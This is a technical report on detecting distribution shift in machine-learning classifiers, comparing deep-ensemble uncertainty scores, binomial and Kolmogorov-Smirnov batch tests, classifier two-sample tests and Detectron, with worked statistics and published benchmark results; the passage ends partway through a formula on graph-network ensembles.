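# Deep ensembles, classifier two-sample tests and Detectron as detectors of distribution shift

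## The problem of detecting shifted inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, gives no warning of a shift because it returns a class and a confidence for any input. Suppose a hospital model predicts every day whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its developers trained it on records from community hospitals, and this month it begins to receive patients from an academic hospital. The inputs, such as laboratory results, imaging reports and admission data, are available immediately, but the outcome can take two weeks to be known. Until then, nobody can compute the model's accuracy on the new patients.

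Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated model deployments using records from 2010 to 2020 for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitoring system detected a difference between academic and community hospitals without using outcome labels. Models from academic hospitals still worked at community hospitals, but using models from community hospitals at academic ones worsened predictions for patients aged 65 or older and had mixed effects for younger patients.

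The training data came from the source distribution, P. Inputs in deployment come from the target distribution, Q, which may or may not equal P. A target batch is a set of n unlabelled deployment inputs that a detector examines together. Held-out source data are samples from P that were not used in training the deployed model, f.

### One input or a whole batch

Hospital staff might want to know whether a particular patient is unlike anyone in the training records, or whether this month's patients, taken together, come from a different population. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses the first question, deciding about one input at a time, while shift detection addresses the second, deciding about a batch. Staff have reason to set aside a single prediction if the patient is unfamiliar, and to retrain or withdraw the model if the population has shifted.

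*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting a single shifted input and detecting a shifted batch as statistical tests on the same score, which measures how well an input suits the model. The single-input test compares the score with a threshold. The batch test compares the distribution of scores in the batch with the distribution on source data. Each test can miss cases that the other detects.

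A batch can be unusual even when no single image in it is. Suppose that a tenth of the handwritten digits in the source data are zeros, and that a batch of 50 digits arrives with no zeros. Every image is an ordinary digit of a kind that appears thousands of times in the model's training data, so an OOD detector has no basis for flagging any of them. Yet a batch of 50 drawn from the source distribution would lack zeros only about once in 200 draws (0.9 to the 50th power is roughly 0.005).

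Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran this experiment in *Failing Loudly*, calling it "knock-out". They removed some or all of the images of one class from the test sets of two standard image collections, then applied their best detector, which compares the classifier's output probabilities on source and target images. It flagged 7% of the shifted batches at 50 images, 40% at 1,000 and 70% at 10,000. A detector built to count zeros would do far better, but a general-purpose one has to cover every kind of change and therefore needs larger samples.

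In the opposite case, a few inputs in a batch are strange and the rest are normal. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the images, the same detector flagged 24% of batches of 50, compared with 61% when they altered all of them. They suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. They also say that their batch tests cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution. The result also depends on how the batch is chosen. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they pooled the whole COVID-19 period, but they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a rolling two-week window.

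### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes how the label depends on the input. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same (statisticians call the inputs "covariates"). For example, the academic hospital might admit more cancer patients, while a patient with given test results has the same risk at either hospital.

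Suppose a new treatment halves the mortality of one group of patients but leaves their admission records unchanged. This is a change in p(y | x), often called concept shift. The model now overestimates the group's risk of death, but p(x) is the same as before. Batches of inputs from before and after the change therefore have the same distribution, and no detector that works without labels can tell them apart.

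Ginsberg (2023) concludes in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified from inputs alone, and counts changes in p(y), the class frequencies, as undetectable. The claim about p(y) is too strong, because a change in class frequencies usually alters the mix of inputs too, as the missing zeros do, and a detector can pick that up. However, the inputs alone do not show which kind of change caused the difference. An alarm is therefore evidence that p(x) has changed, but it does not test the assumption that p(y | x) has stayed the same.

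A detector can raise an alarm even when the model is not failing. A shift is harmful if it makes the deployed model's predictions worse, and many shifts are not harmful. Rabanser and colleagues took photographs of 100 objects, using views from 0 to 175 degrees as source data and views from 180 to 355 degrees as target data, and found a clear shift that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a study that includes the arrival of COVID-19 in X-rays, likewise found that a model's performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have drifted.

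### Testing a batch

Any two batches differ somewhat by chance, so a shift detector needs a rule for how much difference is too much. A two-sample test provides one. Its null hypothesis is that the two samples come from the same distribution (P = Q), and the alternative is that P and Q differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester chooses a significance level α, usually 5%, then reduces the two samples to a single number, the test statistic, which tends to be large when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below α, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

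The p-value is not the probability that P equals Q. A large p-value may only mean that the batch was too small to reveal a change, so it does not show that nothing has changed. The significance level caps the rate of false alarms, so a hospital that tests a fresh batch every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year if its population stays the same.

Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. It depends on how far Q lies from P and on the size of the batch. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, report power as TPR@5, the true positive rate at the 5% significance level. They draw 100 random batches from a shifted distribution and give the share that the test flags when it also flags 5% of unshifted batches. A detector that flagged batches at random would score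 5%.

Two elementary tests recur in everything that follows. The binomial test applies to counts. If each of N independent trials succeeds with probability r under the null hypothesis, the one-sided p-value of h successes is the probability of h or more:

$$\Pr(X \ge h) = \sum_{k=h}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{N-k}$$

Ginsberg gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. With r = ½, the sum is about 0.028, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair in favour of a bias towards heads. A two-sided test, which allows for a bias in either direction, doubles the figure to 0.057 and does not reject the hypothesis at that level. Ginsberg also calculates that the two-sided test has 46% power against a coin that truly lands heads 60% of the time, so a test with 100 tosses misses a bias of that size more often than it detects it. In shift detection,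 the tosses are a classifier's attempts to guess whether an input came from the source or the target.

The binomial test needs a known baseline rate r. If r has to be estimated, the estimate is good enough when there is plenty of source data. When there is little source data, Ginsberg recommends tests that account for uncertainty in both samples, such as Fisher's exact test.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) applies to scores instead of counts. For each sample, take the empirical distribution function F(z), the share of scores at or below z. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

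$$D = \max_z \left| F_P(z) - F_Q(z) \right|$$

If half of the held-out source scores lie at or below 0.2 and only 15% of the batch's scores do, D is at least 0.35. Whether that is significant depends on n. At the 5% level, with a very large source sample, D must exceed about 0.41 for a batch of 10 and about 0.19 for a batch of 50. The test makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, and Ginsberg notes that it therefore has lower power than a test designed for one specific kind of difference.

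The KS test works on one number per input, but an image or a patient record consists of many numbers, so detectors first reduce each input to a score. Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each of a classifier's C output probabilities, one per class, and raised an alarm only if the smallest p-value fell below α/C. With ten classes and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.005. This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, guards against false alarms caused by running many tests.

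In principle, a test for shift can use any score. If P = Q, every function of the input has the same distribution on source and target data, so a significant difference in an OOD score is valid evidence of a shift. Ginsberg expects such tests to be weak against subtle shifts, because OOD scores were designed for single inputs. Two different input distributions can also produce the same distribution of scores, and a test on the scores cannot detect such a shift at any sample size.

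### Measuring OOD detectors

The usual metrics for detecting single shifted inputs are AUROC and FPR95. Both treat the detector as a binary classifier. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better.

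Researchers disagree on which class is the positive one. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts OOD inputs as positives, while *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts in-distribution inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that FPR95 is a different metric under each choice. The two values can differ greatly. For example, a detector might score 90 of 100 unfamiliar inputs above all 100 familiar inputs and the other 10 below them. If OOD is the positive class, catching 95 of the unfamiliar inputs means lowering the threshold past all the familiar ones, so FPR95 is 100%. If in-distribution is the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95 of the familiar inputs lets through only 10 unfamiliar ones, so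 FPR95 is 10%. AUROC is 90% either way.

In this report, unfamiliar inputs are the positives, as shifted batches are in TPR@5, so a false positive is a false alarm. Published FPR95 figures are left in each paper's own convention and can be safely compared only within one paper.

Both metrics also ignore the difficulty of choosing a threshold. Benchmarks typically pair one source dataset with several OOD datasets and let the threshold vary from pair to pair, but a deployed system needs a single threshold, chosen before its inputs are known. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an OOD detector that uses the classifier's highest output probability, with a single threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. ODIN missed 4% of the unfamiliar images from one dataset, 11% from a second and 51% from a third, even though its AUROC on the third looked respectable at 90%.

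### Four approaches, and the name CTST

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. It flags an input as unfamiliar when the networks' averaged prediction is uncertain or when they disagree. Conformal calibration turns a new score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of held-out source data. This requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The classifier two-sample test (CTST) trains a new classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and signals a shift if the classifier does better than chance on held-out inputs. Detectron (Ginsberg et al.) trains new models to stay accurate on source data while disagreeing with f on the target batch. It signals a shift if the models can be trained to disagree with f more often on that batch than on comparable batches of source data.

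The C in CTST, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab abbreviate as C2ST, stands for "classifier", not "conformal". A shift test is "conformal-style" in a looser sense if it compares a statistic with the values that the same statistic takes on held-out source data. Ginsberg and colleagues set Detectron's threshold this way. They run the whole procedure on many batches known to be unshifted and put the threshold where 5% of those batches would exceed it. This takes only source data, so they can do it before deployment. A CTST that uses the binomial test skips this step because its threshold comes from the probabilities of fair coin tosses.

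## How a deep ensemble scores an input

A deep ensemble's score for an input reflects the uncertainty of its networks and their disagreement. Both depend on the training procedure.

### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that most later work follows:

1. Choose a network design and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicted probabilities get the best expected score when they equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies.
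2. Make M copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole labelled training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. For a new input x, average the M sets of class probabilities with equal weight.

If member m gives class c the probability p_m(c | x), the ensemble's prediction is

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c \mid x)$$

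Older ensemble methods often make their members differ by training each one on a different resample of the data. Drawing N examples with replacement from a set of N includes only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments this made the networks worse. They found that random starting weights and shuffling the data gave good results without resampling. They also tried training on slightly perturbed copies of the examples, an optional step that *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) leaves out.

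The recommended default is five networks (M = 5). On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first five networks.

### Why the members agree, and where they may not

Training lowers each network's loss on the same labelled examples, so networks that fit those examples well must give similar answers on similar inputs. Accuracy also limits how often the networks can disagree. Two networks that each classify 90% of source inputs correctly give different labels on at most 20% of them, because they agree wherever both are right. On target inputs their accuracy may be much lower, which would allow them to disagree more often.

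Ensemble members can disagree where the training data impose no constraint. Suppose each member is a linear model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two measurements, and the second measurement is zero in every training example. The error on those examples does not depend on w₂, so training never changes it. Every member learns the same w₁ but keeps its own random starting value of w₂. The members agree on any input with x₂ = 0, but on an input with x₂ = 3, the outputs of two members differ by three times the gap between their starting values of w₂.

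Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a general formula for models that fit a fixed training set exactly. The variance of the members' outputs at x is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. In the example this is α²x₂². The formula grows with distance from the training data in the unseen direction, which is what a detector needs. It also contains α, a setting that the developer chooses. If α is close to zero, the members agree even on inputs about which the training data contain no information. Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and can lie far above or below the true uncertainty.

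*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It also finds that they capture the part of the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, but in its experiments that part appears to be the largest. The absolute size of the disagreement matters less for shift detection than Young's result might suggest, because a batch test compares disagreement on the target batch with disagreement on source data, and any scale factor common to both is harmless. But the method fails if the members barely disagree anywhere.

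Real image classifiers do reach different solutions. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how often two networks predicted different labels for the same image. Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, while networks from different random starts disagreed much more, despite reaching similar accuracy.

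Training does not guarantee that the ensemble's members will make different predictions. Each member's loss is independent of the others' predictions, so nothing penalizes all M networks for computing the same function. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) attribute any difference between members to the random starting weights, the noise from training on small random subsets of the data, and the number of distinct solutions that training can reach. They note that members with different weights can still make the same predictions, since many settings of the weights produce the same function. They also argue that larger networks are less sensitive to their starting weights, which makes variety harder to maintain.

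*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports such a collapse in neural networks that take graphs, such as road-sensor networks, as input. Members with independent starting weights made very similar predictions, and they still agreed under covariate shift, even though their errors grew.

The members can also agree on an unfamiliar input because it resembles a familiar one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs, so experiments have to check whether its members respond differently to unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a term to the training procedure that pushes the members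 to differ from one another, and Detectron trains models to disagree on the target batch.

### Four scores

The entropy of a set of class probabilities measures how evenly they are spread:

$$H[p] = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)\log p(c)$$

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. The logarithm is natural, so the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

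Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H[p̄]. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It can be high because each member is uncertain or because confident members contradict each other. Average member entropy measures only the members' individual uncertainty:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

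$$I = H[\bar p] - \bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_m \,\Vert\, \bar p\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. In the second form, I is the members' average divergence from their joint prediction, so it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. The name comes from information theory. If someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its probabilities, I measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about which member was picked. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement with the same sum but don't divide it by M.

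Vote disagreement ignores the probabilities and looks only at each member's top class:

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all } M \text{ members have the same top class} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding a member can turn a unanimous vote into a split one but never the reverse, so the share of split votes tends to rise with the ensemble size M. A comparison between source and target data must use the same ensemble for both.

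The following table gives the scores for five members and two classes.

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | unanimous |
| All five 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | tied |
| Three 0.99, two 0.01 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 | split |
| Three 0.51, two 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.693 | below 0.001 | split |
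| Three 0.99, two 0.7 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.101 | unanimous |

When all five members output a probability of 0.5, they all indicate that the input is ambiguous. Their vote counts as unanimous if the software always resolves ties the same way. When three members output 0.99 and two output 0.01, the average probability is 0.598. The predictive entropy is 0.674, almost the same as the 0.693 in the ambiguous case, but nearly all of it now comes from disagreement between members, so mutual information clearly separates the two cases.

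The last two rows show that a vote count can mislead, because the vote splits over a trivial difference between 0.51 and 0.49 but stays unanimous despite a substantial one between 0.99 and 0.7. If all five members give the same confident answer to an unfamiliar input, as in the first row, every score wrongly indicates that the input is familiar.

Mutual information, I, is low for an unfamiliar input that makes every member uncertain, even though the input's predictive entropy is high. Predictive entropy cannot exceed log C, so I cannot exceed log C minus the average member entropy. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.6, I is at most 0.093. Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that members have to be confident to disagree strongly. The next section covers how much this matters on real data.

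### From scores to a batch test

To test a whole batch, the tester compares the batch's scores with those of held-out source data. Training inputs are unsuitable because the ensemble members have learned to give the same answers on them. Using them would make the normal level of disagreement look too low, so the test would flag ordinary batches as shifted.

Ginsberg and colleagues built two such tests to compare with Detectron. The first counts split votes. Its null hypothesis is that a target input splits the vote with the same probability r as a source input. If the n inputs in the batch are independent draws, the number of split votes follows a binomial distribution, so a binomial test gives the p-value.

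Suppose the members disagree on 10% of source inputs and on 6 of the 20 inputs in a target batch. The expected number is 2, and the probability of 6 or more is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.011$$

Ginsberg and colleagues' formula doubles this upper-tail probability, which gives about 0.023. Both the one-sided and doubled p-values are below 0.05, so the test signals a shift with either one. With 5 split votes, only the one-sided version would signal a shift, because its p-value is 0.043 and the doubled one is 0.086.

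The paper justifies the doubling by the symmetry of the binomial distribution, but the distribution is symmetric only when r = ½. At r = 0.1, even a batch with no split votes has a probability of 12%, so no low count is as unlikely as 6 split votes. Doubling is therefore conservative here. The test is still not sensitive to unusually few split votes, because the formula uses only the upper tail.

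Small batches cause another difficulty because the number of split votes is always a whole number. With n = 10 and r = 0.1, three or more split votes occur in 7% of unshifted batches and four or more in 1.3%. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore has to require at least four, which loses some power to detect real shifts.

The second test applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to predictive entropies. It uses more information than the vote count. If a hospital starts to receive more borderline patients, the members may all become less certain without splitting their votes more often. The test can detect the resulting rise in entropy, and it can also detect a fall.

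### When the source rate is itself uncertain

The binomial test treats r as known, but the tester has to estimate it from held-out source data. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate from 1,000 source inputs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which has little effect on the test. With 120 inputs, the number Ginsberg and colleagues had for their heart-disease data, the standard error is 2.7 points, so estimates of 5% or 15% are quite possible.

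The problem becomes severe with only 20 source inputs. There is a 12% chance that none of them splits the vote. The estimated rate is then zero, so even one split vote in the target batch appears impossible under the null hypothesis, and the test raises an alarm on 88% of unshifted batches of 20. There is a 27% chance that exactly one source input splits the vote, which gives an estimate of 5%. The one-sided test then raises an alarm at four or more split votes, which occur in 13% of unshifted batches. Averaged over all possible estimates, the false-alarm rate is about 16% instead of the nominal 5%.

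An estimate that is too high makes the test miss shifts instead. If 3 of the 20 source inputs split the vote, the estimated rate is 15% and the alarm requires seven split votes rather than five. For a shifted distribution on which the members disagree 30% of the time, the higher threshold cuts the test's power from 76% to 39%.

Fisher's exact test avoids the mistake. Given the total number of split votes in both samples, it computes the probability that chance alone would put at least the observed number in the target batch. For 6 split votes among 20 target inputs and 2 among 20 source inputs, the one-sided p-value is 0.118, about ten times the binomial figure. If the source sample has 100 split votes among 1,000 inputs, the p-value for the same target batch is about 0.013, close to the binomial result.

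Ginsberg and colleagues also derive a Bayesian comparison of two disagreement rates. It starts by treating every value of each rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then uses the data to compute the probability that the target rate is higher than the source rate. With disagreement on 6 of 20 target inputs and 2 of 20 source inputs, that probability is about 93%. This favours a higher target rate, but much less strongly than a binomial p-value of 0.011 suggests.

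The Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value already accounts for both sample sizes. For tests in general, Ginsberg and colleagues recommend setting the p-value cutoff the same way as Detectron's threshold, from repeated runs on unshifted batches. This can correct for a poorly estimated r, but only with enough source data to supply those batches. Batches drawn repeatedly from the same 20 inputs mostly overlap and add no information about how often the ensemble disagrees on the rest of the source distribution.

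## How well ensemble scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

A batch test on ensemble scores can detect a shift only if unfamiliar inputs score differently from familiar ones. Most of the evidence that they do comes from tests on single inputs, mainly photographs. An ensemble usually detects unfamiliar images somewhat better than one of its members does. The common explanation, that the members disagree more on such images, has much less support.

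### Early results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on letters (NotMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). As they added networks to the ensemble, predictive entropy rose on the letters but stayed low on the digits.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods on a much wider range of data. They distorted test photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate as the distortion grew. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also got worse. Ensembles were the most accurate on distorted images and the best calibrated under strong distortion. Larger ensembles, with up to 50 networks, did better, but most of the gain came from the first five.

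Ensembles did not perform best in every comparison. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the test with digits and letters, most methods gave confident predictions for the letters. A method that learns a probability distribution for each weight did best, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers, the highest entropy came from a single network whose probabilities had been softened using held-out source data. But softening also raises entropy on familiar images, so high entropy on unfamiliar ones does not prove that a detector can separate the two.

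### Mutual information on larger photographs

Xia and Bouganis measured the separation directly. They trained five standard ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tried to detect images from nine other collections, including similar ImageNet classes, plants from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives their results in per cent. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower for FPR95.

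| Score | AUROC, mean of nine | FPR95, mean of nine | FPR95, similar classes | FPR95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 86.0 | 62.1 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| One network, energy | 88.6 | 47.7 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 88.2 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Five networks, average member entropy | 88.1 | 57.5 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 83.5 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
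| Five networks, average energy | 90.2 | 43.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 |

Mutual information, the score that isolates disagreement between ensemble members, performed worst on average, even worse than the entropy of a single network. The gap was 31 percentage points on iNaturalist, and Xia and Bouganis reported a gap of 30 to 40 points on some datasets.

The networks rarely disagreed strongly about the unfamiliar images because each was already uncertain about most of them. The upper bound on mutual information does not explain this by itself, because it is loose with 200 classes (log 200 is about 5.3). The networks mostly spread their probability over the same classes, though they could have spread it over different ones.

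Xia and Bouganis also compared familiar and unfamiliar images that had the same average member entropy. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, was about the same for both, except that it was slightly higher for the textures. It therefore adds little once average member entropy is known. Mutual information also varies much less from image to image than average member entropy does, so predictive entropy, the sum of the two, performs almost the same as average member entropy alone.

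The ranking reversed on one collection, ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. ImageNet-O consists of unfamiliar images selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually confident about these images, which left room for them to disagree. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for inputs that a single network's uncertainty misses.

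### An average of several detectors

Xia and Bouganis propose an explanation other than disagreement among members for why an ensemble detects unfamiliar images better than one network. In their account, each member's entropy separates familiar from unfamiliar images with some errors, and different members make some of their errors on different images. Averaging the scores therefore cancels part of the error, just as averaging several classifiers improves accuracy.

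They make the argument precise by rescaling each member's score into a probability q_m that the input is unfamiliar. Jensen's inequality then gives, for an input that really is unfamiliar,

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log q_m$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average loss of the separate detectors. Suppose three members give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.36, while their separate losses average 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the second member alone would miss the image, but the averaged detector detects it.

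The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best single member may still do better than the ensemble. It also applies to logarithmic loss and does not guarantee a lower FPR95. The table provides stronger evidence, because average member entropy lowers FPR95 from 62.1% to 57.5% without measuring disagreement.

If an ensemble is an average of detectors, a better detector should give a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tested this with energy, a score computed from a network's logits, the raw outputs v_c that it converts into class probabilities:

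$$U(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{v_c}$$

Energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the probabilities lose. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same two probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, because probabilities depend only on the difference between logits, but the energies are about −10.1 and −2.1 respectively. If a network tends to produce large logits for familiar objects, energy can detect an unfamiliar one even when its probabilities look ordinary.

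Averaging energy over the five networks gave the best overall result, with an FPR95 of 43.4%. But the choice of score made more difference than the number of networks. A single network with energy (47.7%) did better than five networks with predictive entropy (58.0%). Every score did poorly on the ImageNet classes that resembled the training classes, with an FPR95 above 80%, and energy had a lower AUROC there than entropy.

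### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Xia and Bouganis tested images that belonged to none of the training classes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested shifts that keep the classes the same. They trained 13 five-network ensembles, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted data were newly collected photographs, photographs from a different source and artificially distorted images.

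They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities by one minus the sum of their squares. For an ensemble, this splits exactly into disagreement and the members' average uncertainty:

$$1-\sum_c \bar p(c)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_c \left(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(1-\sum_c p_m(c)^2\right)$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the members' predictions. As expected, it was usually higher on shifted images. Abe and colleagues then compared shifted and unshifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The variance was nearly identical on the two sets, with differences of at most a few percentage points, many of them not statistically significant. If the shift itself caused disagreement, the variance should still have been higher on the shifted images.

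A test on split votes is still valid despite this result, because disagreement rises under shift and a batch test can detect the rise. But disagreement rises because each member becomes less certain, so a test on the members' average uncertainty should detect much the same shifts, and might do so with only one network.

Abe and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian inference, which ensembles are often said to approximate, shows extra variance on unfamiliar inputs even after this adjustment. The linear model described earlier does too, because its members disagree in any direction that the training data leave unconstrained. However, trained image classifiers do not behave much like either one.

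### One larger network

The variance term also equals the amount by which averaging the members' predictions lowers the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), whatever the true label is. Abe and colleagues used this to ask whether an ensemble improves predictions in a way that a larger network cannot.

An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single, wider network had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. They also helped on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two ensembles of matched accuracy. On this evidence, disagreement among an ensemble's members marks images that a larger network would handle better, and familiar data contains such images too.

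The same study plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones for many single models. The points lay close to a line, and the ensembles fell on it too. An ensemble was more accurate under shift than its members, but by no more than its higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

Abe and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always easy to find a single network that matches an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether extra size alone explains the benefit of an ensemble, and in their experiments it did not. Doubling the width of their networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion.

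Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, trained two families of ImageNet classifiers at five sizes each and used energy for OOD detection on images of other classes. Adding a second network of the same size reliably reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Making a single network larger did not reliably reduce that share, and in one family it sometimes failed to help with the iNaturalist plants.

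These findings can all be true. Abe and colleagues studied accuracy and calibration on familiar classes, and they matched the larger network's performance to the ensemble's. Xia and Bouganis studied the detection of new classes and made networks larger without matching them to the ensemble. Their result is a good reason to add members to an ensemble, but not to measure disagreement, because an average of energies doesn't measure how much the members disagree.

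The kind of member also affects how well an ensemble separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each member has a distribution over its weights. The Bayesian ensembles had a higher AUROC for OOD detection, but with 10 or 20 members they made worse predictions on familiar data. The best variant depended on the dataset and the model.

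### When every member makes the same mistake

Averaging removes only the errors that members do not share. For a rough estimate of how many they share, suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar images, and that one network has an AUROC of 86%, the average for entropy in the table. If five such networks made independent errors, averaging their scores would raise the AUROC to about 99%. The ensemble reached 88%, so the five networks must be wrong mostly about the same images.

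The networks in an ensemble share errors because they have the same training data, design and objective. If a feature predicts the label well in the training data, every network is likely to rely on it. An unfamiliar input with that feature then gets the same confident answer from all of them, so every score computed from their probabilities makes the input look familiar.

The network's design can force agreement among ensemble members even more directly. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* tests ensembles of five networks on eight graph datasets. On classification tasks, using an ensemble instead of a single network raised the probability assigned to the correct labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image studies. On tasks that involve predicting a number, the gain was typically about 5%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same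 results.

The ensemble's gain did not grow under shift. In one classification test, the networks trained on nodes whose neighbours had few links to each other, then made predictions for nodes in densely linked neighbourhoods. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.617 to 0.474, while the ensemble's advantage in likelihood stayed below 1%. This study measured the quality of predicted probabilities, not OOD detection rates, but a disagreement score cannot detect a shift if the members still agree as their errors grow.

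A graph network computes each node's prediction partly from its neighbours, which makes predictions on linked nodes similar. At the training nodes, all members fit the known labels and so agree. Moving away from those nodes, each member's prediction changes only gradually, which leaves little room for the members to separate. For networks that fit the training labels exactly, the paper proves a limit on their total disagreement:

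$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\left[g(v)\right] \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

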